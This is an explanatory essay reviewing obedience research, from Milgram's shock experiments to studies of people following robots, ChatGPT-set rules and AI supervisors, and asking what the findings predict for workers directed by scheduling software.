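# What obedience research suggests about AI systems that direct people

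## The question and how obedience is measured

Obedience research, a branch of social psychology, measures how far people will follow instructions they would rather not follow. It began with laboratory experiments in which human authorities gave the instructions. Since the early 2010s, researchers have run versions of these experiments with robots and on-screen agents giving the instructions. Employers, meanwhile, have begun using software to set workers' routes, shifts and tasks.

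Suppose a home-care worker has six visits to make in an afternoon. Her agency's scheduling system reorders them, moving a diabetic client who needs help with insulin before dinner from third to last. The worker thinks this is a mistake, but her app has a button for accepting the new route and no obvious way to query it. She accepts the route and follows it. What can we predict from existing experiments and workplace studies about how often people will carry out an AI system's orders?

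### Obedience, compliance and reliance

A manager could learn from the agency's records that the worker followed the route, but not why. Not knowing the reason causes a good deal of trouble in this field, so the terms need to be defined early.

Compliance means doing what an instruction says, for whatever reason. It is the broadest term, and most studies measure only compliance.

Reliance means following a system because one believes it is probably right. If she drove the route because she guessed that the system had information she lacked (perhaps a colleague had already visited the client), she relied on it. Obedience means doing what an authority orders because the authority orders it, typically despite reluctance. If she still thought the route was wrong but drove it because she felt that setting routes was the agency's job and driving them was hers, she obeyed. If she drove it only because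 declining routes lowers her rating, which determines her hours for the next week, she complied without relying on the system or, in the strict sense, obeying it.

The textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* (Uzelac and Yang) defines obedience as following an authority's orders, "often without questioning the morality or consequences". The quoted part fits the evidence poorly, because many people in the best-known obedience experiment questioned the morality out loud and continued anyway.

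The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the system's error rate might help a worker who relies too much on the system, but it would not help one who already knows the route is wrong and follows it because they need the hours.

### Milgram's procedure

The psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each man received $4.50, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs for turning up, no matter what happened next.

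Each man came to Yale University and met an experimenter in a gray technician's coat and a second volunteer, who was actually an accountant Milgram had trained for the part. A rigged draw always made the real participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher faced a generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels started at "Slight Shock" and went up to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The teacher received one real 45-volt shock to convince him that the generator was real.

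The teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move one step up the scale. The learner, who received no real shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. He did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter instructed the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him.

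When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods, scripted phrases for keeping him going, always in the same order. "Please continue" came first, then "The experiment requires that you continue", then a statement that going on was "absolutely essential", and last "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. If he gave in and hesitated again later, the experimenter started again with the first prod.

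Twenty-six of the 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. The obedience rate, which is the proportion of participants who carry on to the end of the procedure, was therefore 65 percent. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Afterwards they rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale, though later critics doubt how many really believed in the shocks. Milgram had also described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted an average obedience rate of 1.2 percent. Because people's predictions about obedience can be so wrong, surveys asking whether they would follow a machine's orders also deserve suspicion.

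An obedience rate depends heavily on what the researcher counts as full obedience. Nobody in this experiment stopped before 300 volts, so the rate would have been 100 percent if the generator had ended there. Counting individual shocks gives another figure. By Milgram's distribution of stopping points, the men delivered 1,080 of the 1,200 shocks that full obedience required, or 90 percent. Workplace researchers usually use a similar measure, the deviation rate, which is the share of instructions that workers do not carry out as given. A laboratory obedience rate of 65 percent and a workplace deviation rate of 10 percent can therefore describe the same behavior, so the laboratory rate does not by itself show weaker compliance.

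Researchers also dispute whether Milgram measured obedience in the strict sense. An Open University analysis of recordings from 140 of his sessions found that the polite "please continue" was central to the procedure, while the experimenter's attempts to argue tended to end with the participant walking out. Uzelac and Yang describe later experiments in which people complied less as the prods grew more forceful, and in which appeals to the value of the science worked better than anything resembling an order. One interpretation is that the participants were cooperating with a project they believed in. Part of the pattern could be an artifact, because Milgram's participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the first three. Even so, an AI system may get more compliance by giving a reason connected to a goal the worker shares than by issuing bare commands.

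### Distance, setting and absence

Milgram went on to run more than twenty versions of the experiment, changing who sat where, who gave the orders and what building they were in. He reported most of them in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*. For *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) later checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. The table gives the versions most relevant to machines.

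| What changed | Reached 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in next room, pounds on wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner's cries audible through the wall | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher must force learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Plainer laboratory, learner mentions a heart condition | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Experimenter leaves, gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
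| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport, no visible tie to Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, another volunteer proposes the shocks | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Experimenter leaves after putting another volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues could pool, 43.6 percent of the 740 participants went to the end. The famous 65 percent is toward the high end of the procedure's results.

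Bringing the victim closer to the teacher cut obedience by more than half between the first row and the fourth. Milgram offered several explanations, among them that a visible victim is harder to put out of mind and can watch what the teacher is doing. A dispatcher's software often keeps the worker far from the person harmed by a bad instruction, who may be only a name on a screen. The home-care worker is an exception, because she will have to face her client at the end of the day.

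Removing the experimenter had the larger effect. When he gave orders by telephone, the number of people who obeyed fully fell from 26 to 9. Several of those who stayed at the generator cheated, giving the lowest shock while assuring him that they were raising the level as told. They found it easier to deceive him than to refuse him. This doesn't show that a machine, which also has no physical presence, would get about the same 22.5 percent, because the telephone changed two things at once: the experimenter could no longer look the teacher in the eye or see the switches. A scheduling system can't look anyone in the eye, but it may log every button press. Milgram's data include no condition with that combination. The recorded instructions come nearest to a machine giving the orders. Six more people obeyed fully with them than in the telephone condition, but with 40 people in each group that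 difference could easily be chance.

Setting mattered less than most people expect. The Bridgeport office belonged to a company Milgram had invented, and some participants explicitly questioned whether the operation was legitimate, but nearly half still obeyed to the end. Milgram did not find the drop in obedience from Yale statistically significant, and Haslam and colleagues found no independent effect of setting.

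Milgram ran his versions one after another over many months, so other differences between them could have affected all these comparisons. Medical Xpress (2024) reported an experiment that the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues designed to avoid this problem by varying the spatial layout within a single study. People again obeyed more when they were close to the authority, so that effect, at least, does not seem to be due to the order in which Milgram ran his versions.

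### Role pressure, enforcement and perceived knowledge

Three different things can produce compliance with an instruction, and each leads to its own prediction about machines.

Role pressure, which Milgram set out to study, is compliance that comes from the instructor's recognized position, such as experimenter or supervisor. Milgram argued that an authority's power comes from a perceived place in a social structure and owes little to personality. The last two rows of the table fit this. A volunteer with no standing got 4 of 20 people to the end, while one whom the experimenter had put in charge got 11 of 20. (Haslam and colleagues instead attribute the low figure to the experimenter having left the shock level to the participants' discretion in that version.) If this applies to machines, software should get little obedience on its own account and considerably more once an employer has visibly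 appointed it.

Milgram's observations are mixed on whether people would feel role pressure from a machine. Obedience collapsed when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, which suggests that it depended largely on the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face, and that a machine might have less authority. But Milgram also noticed that participants heard "the experiment requires" as a demand that came from no person's will, and never asked whose experiment it was. "The system requires it" could work the same way. People's uncertainty about their rights also helps the authority. A nurse who went to 450 volts explained afterwards that she knew she could question a doctor's dosage in a hospital, but had no idea what she was entitled to do in the laboratory. The home-care worker with no query button is closer to the nurse's position in the laboratory than in the hospital. Researchers measure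 role pressure by putting a robot or an on-screen agent in the experimenter's place, giving it prods to use, and comparing the obedience rate with that for a human in the same role.

Enforcement is compliance that comes from monitoring, pay, ratings or the threat of dismissal. Milgram deliberately excluded it from his experiments. His participants could leave with their money and face no punishment, and he thought compliance under threat was a different phenomenon, which ends when the person making the threat leaves. His obedience rates therefore cannot be used as estimates for workplaces, where refusing may mean losing a shift. They are not a minimum for workplaces either, because his participants had volunteered to help with science, and employees may feel no such goodwill toward a scheduling app.

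When an employer enforces the instructions, it hardly matters whether the instructor is a machine or whether anyone respects it. Compliance should depend on what the system can detect and how the employer penalizes it, and should fall wherever workers can deviate unseen, as the men instructed by telephone did. The field evidence comes from platform and warehouse records, surveys, and interviews with the people the software directs. Deviation rates are the natural measure, though they understate resistance if workers have learned to keep deviations out of the log.

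Perceived knowledge is compliance based on the belief that the instructor knows more than the person complying. It is the usual source of reliance, but it also appeared in Milgram's laboratory. Pasqual Gino (a pseudonym), a water inspector, continued to 450 volts in the telephone version of the experiment while believing that he had killed the learner. He explained that Yale knew what was going on and said, "They know more than I do."

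This belief can lead people to obey a machine even if it has no rank and no power to punish them. Compliance should rise with the system's reputation and track record, drop after visible errors, and be highest where people cannot check the answer themselves. Of the three sources, this belief should grow most directly as AI systems become more capable. To measure it, some researchers let people compare their own judgment with a system's advice, vary the system's accuracy, and count how often people defer to it. Others stage emergencies and watch whether people follow a robot toward the wrong exit.

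Real cases mix enforcement, perceived knowledge and role pressure. Gino also compared his conduct with following a lieutenant's orders in the service, which is role pressure, and the home-care worker may partly trust the schedule, partly defer to the agency and also worry about her rating. Separating the three takes an experiment that changes one at a time. Researchers could tell some workers that declining a route will never affect their hours, and any fall in compliance would be due to enforcement. They could tell others that the system gets one route in five wrong, and any fall would be due to perceived knowledge. If people still drive a route they believe is wrong when they have nothing to lose by declining it, role pressure is the most likely remaining explanation.

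## Obedience to a robot that runs the session

To test role pressure from a machine, researchers introduce a robot as the experimenter or coach, set a task that soon becomes unpleasant, and have the robot prod anyone who tries to stop. Participants can usually leave without losing anything, so the robot has little means of enforcement, and many of the tasks are too simple to require its expertise. Several of these experiments use boredom instead of electric shocks, which is easier to defend to an ethics committee and much closer to office work.

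### Renaming files by hand

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to change the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand. The cover story was that a machine-learning system needed as many examples as possible. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Participants did not know in advance how many batches there would be.

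Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, described the sessions in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat. The other half worked under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice. A hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room. The researchers told everyone three times that they could leave at any time. When someone tried to leave, the experimenter began with "Please continue. We need more data" and moved through firmer prods to "The experiment requires that you continue." A participant who kept refusing could go, and otherwise the session ended after 80 minutes.

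Of the participants directed by the human, 86 percent reached the 80-minute mark, compared with 46 percent of those directed by the robot. Since the two groups were about equal in size, the most likely counts are 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13, a difference of about six people. The robot's result is more surprising, because Young and Cormier had expected people to more or less ignore the robot.

Participants argued with the Nao, proposed compromises and pointed out that they were free to leave, and many then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they thought the robot might have been broken. People who suspect a malfunction and carry on are not relying on the robot's judgment, so this looks like obedience in the strict sense. It is less clear whom they were obeying. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers raising the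 possibility that participants shift the authority from the robot to a person, presumably whoever put the robot there.

The two groups differed in more than whether a human or a robot was in charge. According to IEEE Spectrum, the operator deliberately made the Nao's replies less varied than the actor's, and the robot needed "thinking time" before it spoke. The researchers also told participants that they were testing the robot for the engineering department. Participants who believed that might have stayed to help with the test or to see what the robot would do next. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the experiment by the same researchers, limits its claim to "our particular robot", which seems right.

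The Manitoba group then tried other machines. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young) compared a Nao with a disc-shaped Roomba and with a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. It also compared an autonomous robot with a remote-controlled one. Of the 32 participants, 44 percent stayed to the end. A longer paper, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), covered the whole series. It reported rates of 46 percent for the Nao, 38 percent for the disc and 50 percent for the server, and found no effect of the robot's body or its perceived autonomy. But with 32 people divided among that many conditions, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The paper's figures for the human and the Nao also match those of the 2013 experiment, so they almost certainly come from the same sessions and don't count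 as a replication.

The server is the most useful case for anyone interested in software because it had no face or limbs, yet people obeyed it about as often as the humanoid. Four or five people in a group of that size prove very little, but nothing here suggests that a machine needs a humanlike body before people will obey it.

A separate team in Poland repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found obedience rates of 63 percent under the robot and 75 percent under a human. They described the robot's rate as "notably lower", while SWPS University, where they work, called it "slightly lower" in its announcement. Reliably detecting a true gap of 12 points takes about 230 people per group, several times as many as obedience experiments usually recruit, so this gap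 is easy to overinterpret.

The quality of the work differed more. SWPS University reports that people under the human took an average of 23 seconds per file and renamed 355 files, while people under Pepper took 82 seconds and renamed 224. If everyone under Pepper had worked at that slower pace for the same length of time, the total would have fallen by about 70 percent, but it fell by 37 percent. A few people who had nearly stopped working probably raised the average time, even though a pause of more than ten seconds was enough to prompt a prod.

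A participant who stays until the end but barely works still counts as obedient, and the men who cheated in Milgram's telephone condition did something similar. An employer who replaced a human supervisor with a robot and tracked only how many people stayed at their desks would miss much of the drop in work.

### Practicing for a robot coach

In the Manitoba study, the human could talk more freely than the robot, so he may have done better because he could argue better. Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, dealt with this by making the human as limited as the robots. Their human coach spoke only scripted lines, moved very little and did not respond to questions the script didn't cover.

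Participants learned to pick out hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. The researchers told them to practice until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist, and introduced a coach named Alex who would give feedback. The computer showed invented scores slightly above the pass mark, so participants had good reason to think they were ready. The first four times they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practicing, starting with "Please continue with practice." By the fourth request, the coach conceded that their performance was sufficient but insisted that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session.

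The researchers measured how long people practiced between their first request and their fifth. They tested 60 civilians, ten in each of six groups, and then 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, 20 to 27 for each coach. The table gives the averages in minutes.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao, small humanoid | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba, disc-shaped | 9.8 | 11.4 |
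| Baxter, humanoid about six feet tall | not tested | 7.8 |

The human coach got people to do more than twice as much extra practice as any robot did, and her advantage can't have come from better conversation. Physical presence does not explain much of it either. The half of the civilians who saw their coach only by live video practiced for 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.6 for those with the coach in the room, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers found no sign that the human's advantage depended on her being in the room, but ten people per group is very few for that comparison.

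Haring and colleagues had no group without a coach, so the roughly ten minutes of obedience does not measure the robots' influence alone. Some people might have practiced for a few more minutes between requests anyway. The procedure did not force anyone to put in extra time, since two civilians, both with the Roomba, made all five requests without practicing any further. The comparison between human and robot is still valid because the lack of a group without a coach affects both.

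The Academy had trained the cadets to follow orders, but they practiced under a robot for about as long as the civilians did, roughly nine and a half minutes. Haring and colleagues concluded that experience with a chain of command does not make people more compliant with a robot. The cadets' human coach, however, was a fourth-year cadet who outranked the participants, most of whom were in their first year. An experimenter had given the robots their job, but they had no rank, and nobody tested what would happen if an officer formally put one in command. These results are about what one would expect if military obedience depends on recognized positions, which is how Milgram would have explained it.

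Unlike the Polish file renamers, these participants kept working properly, finding targets about as accurately under a robot as under the human. This may be because the practice was meant to help them pass their own test, whereas the file renamers were producing data for someone else. That purpose also makes the experiment a less pure test of obedience, since some participants may have taken the coach's prods as advice. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback was not much help, and Haring and colleagues suspect that unhelpful feedback hurt the robots more than it hurt the human.

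### Size, manner and rank

Haring and colleagues added Baxter to the cadet experiment because they wondered whether the first two robots were too small and cute to command much respect. Cadets practiced least with Baxter, though the differences among the robots could easily be due to chance.

A more recent experiment suggests that greater size can even reduce compliance with a robot. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), 44 students finished a short computer task and were waiting for their course credit when a robotic service table rolled in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question personality questionnaire. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions when the table was 95 centimeters tall and 80.6 when it was 132 centimeters tall. Nearly as many picked up the tablet from the tall table (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22), so height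 mainly affected how long they kept going. Students also reported more discomfort with the tall table.

The result only just reached statistical significance, and it concerns a favor. The table had no position of authority and did not prod anyone, so people who liked it may have felt more generous. Faber and colleagues similarly suggest that people may comply with a person because of that person's power and with a robotic object because it seems pleasant. If so, making a robot more imposing could make people less willing to help it without giving it any authority.

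An unpleasant robot does seem to help people concentrate. Houser (2018), in *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance*, describes an experiment in which 58 young adults did the Stroop task, naming the color a word appears in while ignoring what the word says. They did better under a "mean" robot than under a "nice" one. The result doesn't show that people would put up with a mean robot for longer.

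In 2021, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat tested how telling people that a robot is in charge affects its persuasiveness, using a Pepper robot and 32 participants. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes the experiment. For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. For the rest, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Pepper then tried to influence participants' answers in attention and memory tasks, offering money for correct answers in one round and taking money away for wrong ones in another. It was generally more persuasive as a helper.

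Saunderson suggests that people do not yet see a robot as a legitimate authority, or that an authoritative robot threatens them. The second explanation fits his observation that men in particular resisted it. But he also told Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that he "wasn't even in the room" when Pepper was the experimenter. Pepper therefore had a human vouching for it only when it was the helper, which may have made it more persuasive in that role. Designers who conclude from the result that they should make robots friendlier could be mistaken.

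Persuasion is also different from obedience. Participants in the Toronto experiment were deciding whether to rely on Pepper's answer over their own, and a bossy manner gave them no reason to think its memory was better. Putting a robot in charge could easily make it worse at changing people's minds but better at getting them to do something they still think is wrong. The experiment can't test that, because nobody asked the participants to act against their judgment.

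### Electric shocks and chicken dances

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a shortened version of Milgram's own task. It stops at the tenth switch, or 150 volts, which is as far as ethics rules now allow. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a robot. None of them knew that the person receiving the shocks was an actor.

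In both the professor's group and the robot's group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the other two in the professor's group refused at the seventh and ninth switches, and the other two in the robot's group both refused at the eighth.

People also seem willing to embarrass themselves when a machine tells them to. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) recruited 60 women for what they called a creativity test. Each woman sat alone in a laboratory and took instructions over video chat from either a woman or an animated female virtual agent. The first of the 18 tasks was to write down words that rhyme with "tree". Later ones included dancing the chicken dance, pulling a condom over a banana, galloping across the room like a horse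 and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. The last was to pocket a pen on the way out.

About 45 percent of the women completed all 18 tasks, with no real difference between the groups. The groups also reported similar levels of stress and shame. Schneeberger and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Isabelle Menne had people do eight shameful tasks, such as tearing a page out of a book. Among people with a human instructor, 77 percent completed all eight tasks, compared with 76 percent of those with a Nao robot.

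A machine might have less authority than a human but also cause less embarrassment, and the two effects on obedience could cancel out. Schneeberger and colleagues cite some support for this in earlier research, where people in a mock health examination felt more shame in front of a humanoid robot than in front of a plain technical box. In their own experiment, however, the women reported as much shame in front of the agent as in front of the human, so cancellation does not explain the result unless those self-reports are very inaccurate.

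### Why the human's advantage comes and goes

So humans did much better than robots at keeping people on tedious tasks in North America, and perhaps somewhat better in Poland. Humans did no better than robots at getting people to give shocks or do a chicken dance. Why did the results differ?

For the shocks, the most likely explanation is that ten switches are too few to distinguish a weak authority from a strong one, because the procedure ends before most people would refuse. All 40 men in Milgram's first experiment went past 150 volts, the tenth switch. Polish researchers have repeatedly found that about 90 percent of people complete this short version when a human is in charge. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people reached the tenth switch, and an earlier partial replication, described by the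 British Psychological Society, also found 90 percent.

The shock experiment rules out a collapse in obedience. If the true rate of obedience to the robot in this procedure were 46 percent, as in Manitoba, 18 out of 20 would be close to impossible. But if the true rate were 78 percent, 12 points below the professor's, 18 or more people out of 20 would still go to the end about 15 percent of the time. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the robot had the same authority as the professor or somewhat less.

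A ceiling of this kind can't explain the results for the embarrassing tasks, because 45 percent of the women finished, which left plenty of room for the human to do better. With thirty people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as Manitoba's.

Duration might explain more. Someone renaming files for 80 minutes has many chances to reconsider and may hear the same prods several times, while someone giving ten shocks or working through 18 short tasks always has a new step to complete. Perhaps a robot can get people to finish a short series of steps, but they stop obeying once its prods start to sound repetitive. Haring and colleagues added up practice time across all four prods, so their total can't show whether each prod kept people practicing for less time than the one before. Researchers could check by reporting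 when each attempt to quit occurred and how long the person continued afterwards.

The Manitoba researchers had another explanation. As Schneeberger and colleagues report it, participants' feedback suggested that they felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. That commitment could matter a lot when the experimenter is sitting nearby, visibly waiting for the data, and might matter less over video. This would fit the result with the virtual agent, because the human instructor in that experiment also appeared by video. But the human coach in the radar experiment seems to have kept her advantage over video. The tasks differed and the groups were small, so neither result settles the question.

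A machine's orders might also be easier to dismiss when they seem pointless. "Please continue" after the thousandth file can sound like a program stuck in a loop, and some of the Manitoba participants did suspect a fault. In the shock experiment, by contrast, each order follows from a rule the participant learned at the start. The embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, were strange, but they may not have seemed pointless to the women, who thought they were taking a creativity test, where strange requests are normal.

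Milgram's own variations are of limited help in explaining these results. Haslam and colleagues found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was directive, consistent and legitimate. A robot with a fixed script is directive and consistent in nearly all of these experiments, including the ones where people obeyed it less, so those two properties can't explain the difference. Legitimacy could explain it only if people thought a robot had more legitimate authority to order electric shocks than clerical work, and it's hard to think why they would.

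National differences are another possible explanation, since the widest gaps come from Canada and the United States. Maj, Grzyb and Doliński worked on both Polish experiments, so comparing the two holds the country and much of the research team constant. The gap was 12 points in the tedious task and zero in the shock task, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the Polish gaps may not really differ.

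That leaves duration, personal obligation and apparent pointlessness, and the existing data can't separate them. Humans did better in the experiments that used one long, repetitive task and no better in those that used a short series of distinct acts. Testing duration would require having the same human and the same robot each direct a ten-minute and an 80-minute version of the same job. If the human's advantage appeared only in the longer version, duration would be the likely cause. Telling half the participants why the work was needed would test the effect of apparent pointlessness.

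The file-renaming results are the better starting point for the home-care worker, because she also receives instructions one after another through a long shift. In those experiments, between 38 and 63 percent of people directed by the robots and the server continued to the end, even though they knew they could leave without penalty.

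## Arbitrary rules and unethical instructions from software

Most workplace software gives instructions on a screen, often without a reason, and has no body or voice to press the worker to continue. Experiments with this kind of instruction seem to contradict each other. People followed a pointless rule as often when ChatGPT had chosen it as when a person had, but on moral matters they complied with an AI supervisor less than with a human one.

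### A rule that served no purpose

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people would give up money to follow a rule that benefited nobody. They recruited 977 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant saw 20 coins worth $0.10 each on a screen. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign, and the rule was to wait until it changed to a plus before pressing the button. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule could earn at most $0.80 of a possible $2.00.

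Participants knew that the sign would change, but not when. Before starting, they had to calculate their earnings from stopping at two different moments, so they almost certainly knew that waiting would cost them money. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. The researchers paid each participant's bonus on only one of four parts of the study, picked at random, which made the real cost of following the rule smaller than it appears. If each part was equally likely to be picked, that cost averaged about 30 cents.

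In the instructions, 487 participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 read that a fellow Prolific user had. Both statements had some basis. When the researchers described the task to ChatGPT in 100 separate chats, it chose the rule in 45 of them, and 28 percent of the people in an earlier pilot had also chosen it.

Suri and colleagues expected more people to follow the human's rule, but 64.3 percent of participants followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 percent followed the human's. A small study can miss a real difference, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, a related experiment's upper estimate of how much people change their behavior to suit the experimenter. The test ruled out a difference that large. The raw counts are compatible with a gap of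 up to about 5 points in either direction, far smaller than the 40-point gap between the human and the robot in the Manitoba file-renaming experiment.

Suri and colleagues use a framework called CRISP to explain why nearly two-thirds of people would pay to follow a pointless rule. In this framework, compliance (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and preferences about what happens to other people (P). In the coins task, the incentives favored breaking the rule and nobody else's welfare was at stake, so the remaining explanations are respect for rules and social expectations.

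To measure the effect of expectations, Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the rule if various proportions of other people disapproved of breaking it. The answers could also determine participants' bonus, which gave them a reason to answer seriously. If no more than a fifth of others disapproved, about 44 percent of each group said they would follow the rule. If more than four-fifths disapproved, the figure rose to 74 percent for ChatGPT's rule and 80 percent for the human's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar but weaker when the question was about how many others followed the rule. Roughly a third of participants would follow the rule whatever other people thought, which Suri and colleagues interpret as respect for rules in itself.

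Participants who guessed that more people had followed the rule were more likely to have followed it themselves. But they guessed after the coins task, so some may have assumed that others had made the same choice as them. The guesses are weaker evidence than the answers about what people would do in different circumstances.

Trust in the rule setter did not explain who complied. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups, at 2.87 out of 5 for AI and 2.83 for other Prolific users, so, as Suri and colleagues note, it could explain little. General attitudes toward AI varied widely, but they didn't predict compliance with ChatGPT's rule either. A simpler explanation may be that trust matters when an instructor could be right or wrong, and the coins rule was neither. Participants already knew that waiting would lose them money, so those who waited were not relying on ChatGPT's judgment.

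This experiment shows that most people will follow a posted rule at a small cost to themselves, and that learning an AI chose the rule doesn't make them less willing. It doesn't show that ChatGPT has as much authority as a boss, because the human was an anonymous stranger with no standing and the researchers delivered both rules. Suri and colleagues also report that compliance in their related experiment was much the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. The coins task therefore seems insensitive to who sets the rule, and it might show no gap even between a manager and a passerby.

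Participants felt more strongly that the human's rule came from a real person than that ChatGPT's did, with average ratings of 3.43 and 2.45 out of 5. They also felt less close to ChatGPT than to other Prolific users, rating their closeness at 3.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.7. People who felt closer to the rule setter were more willing to follow the rule in the what-if questions. In the coins task itself, 67 percent of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT followed its rule, compared with 62 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

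Suppose the home-care worker's app tells her to wait for a green check mark before she leaves a client's house. These results suggest that she will probably wait if it is only a minor inconvenience, even if she knows that the rule was generated by software.

### Supervisors who give moral instructions

The route that delays a diabetic client's insulin differs because she thinks following it could hurt someone. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, in which people consistently adhered less to unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The difference also depended on employees' characteristics, including their age and general tendency to comply without dissent.

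Lanz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to perceived mind, the extent to which people think someone or something can think and feel. In their first experiment, perceived mind statistically accounted for some of the effect of having an AI supervisor. That analysis can't establish the cause, because people who see less mind in a machine may differ from others in many ways. They therefore manipulated perceived mind in two further experiments, one with two AI supervisors and the other with two human supervisors. In their fourth experiment, which gave participants a financial incentive, people again resisted an AI supervisor's unethical instructions more than a human's.

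People also seem to resist machines that ask them to do good, so their resistance to unethical instructions may not mean that they keep a clearer conscience when a machine gives the orders. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in which participants imagined working for a company with either a human or an AI supervisor. In one, participants first decided how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would spend on environmental volunteering. The supervisor then emailed them a recommendation of 416 hours, or eight hours every weekend, and they decided again.

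Xu and colleagues scored compliance by how far people moved from their own plan toward the recommendation:

compliance = (final decision − initial decision) / (recommendation − initial decision)

Someone who planned 100 hours and raised it to 258 would score 0.5, because 258 is halfway from 100 to 416. A score of 0 means the supervisor had no effect. The table gives the average scores from the five experiments that made a simple comparison between a human and an AI.

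| What the supervisor recommended | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 5,600 yuan from a 10,000-yuan bonus for a teammate in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan from the same bonus for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

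In the first four rows, the gap was a modest 0.30 to 0.37 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person with a human supervisor would comply more than a randomly chosen person with an AI supervisor about 60 percent of the time. Many people still moved a long way toward the AI's figure.

The result in the first row is the least certain. A participant whose initial plan was already close to the recommendation could get a very large positive or negative score by changing it slightly, and scores in the AI group were nearly three times as spread out as in the human group. The difference between the groups also fell just short of statistical significance once Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The general pattern is more convincing than this one result because the other four experiments support it.

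Xu and colleagues think the main explanation is lower evaluation apprehension, meaning that people worry less about what an AI supervisor will think of them, rather than perceived mind. In the experiment with the teammate in hardship, participants did report less worry about the AI's opinion, but this accounted for only 0.04 of the 0.35 gap in compliance. In the experiment with the sick child, it accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. The teammate experiment also measured perceived mind, which did not significantly explain the gap, but the result was so close to the significance threshold that it hardly counts against Lanz and colleagues.

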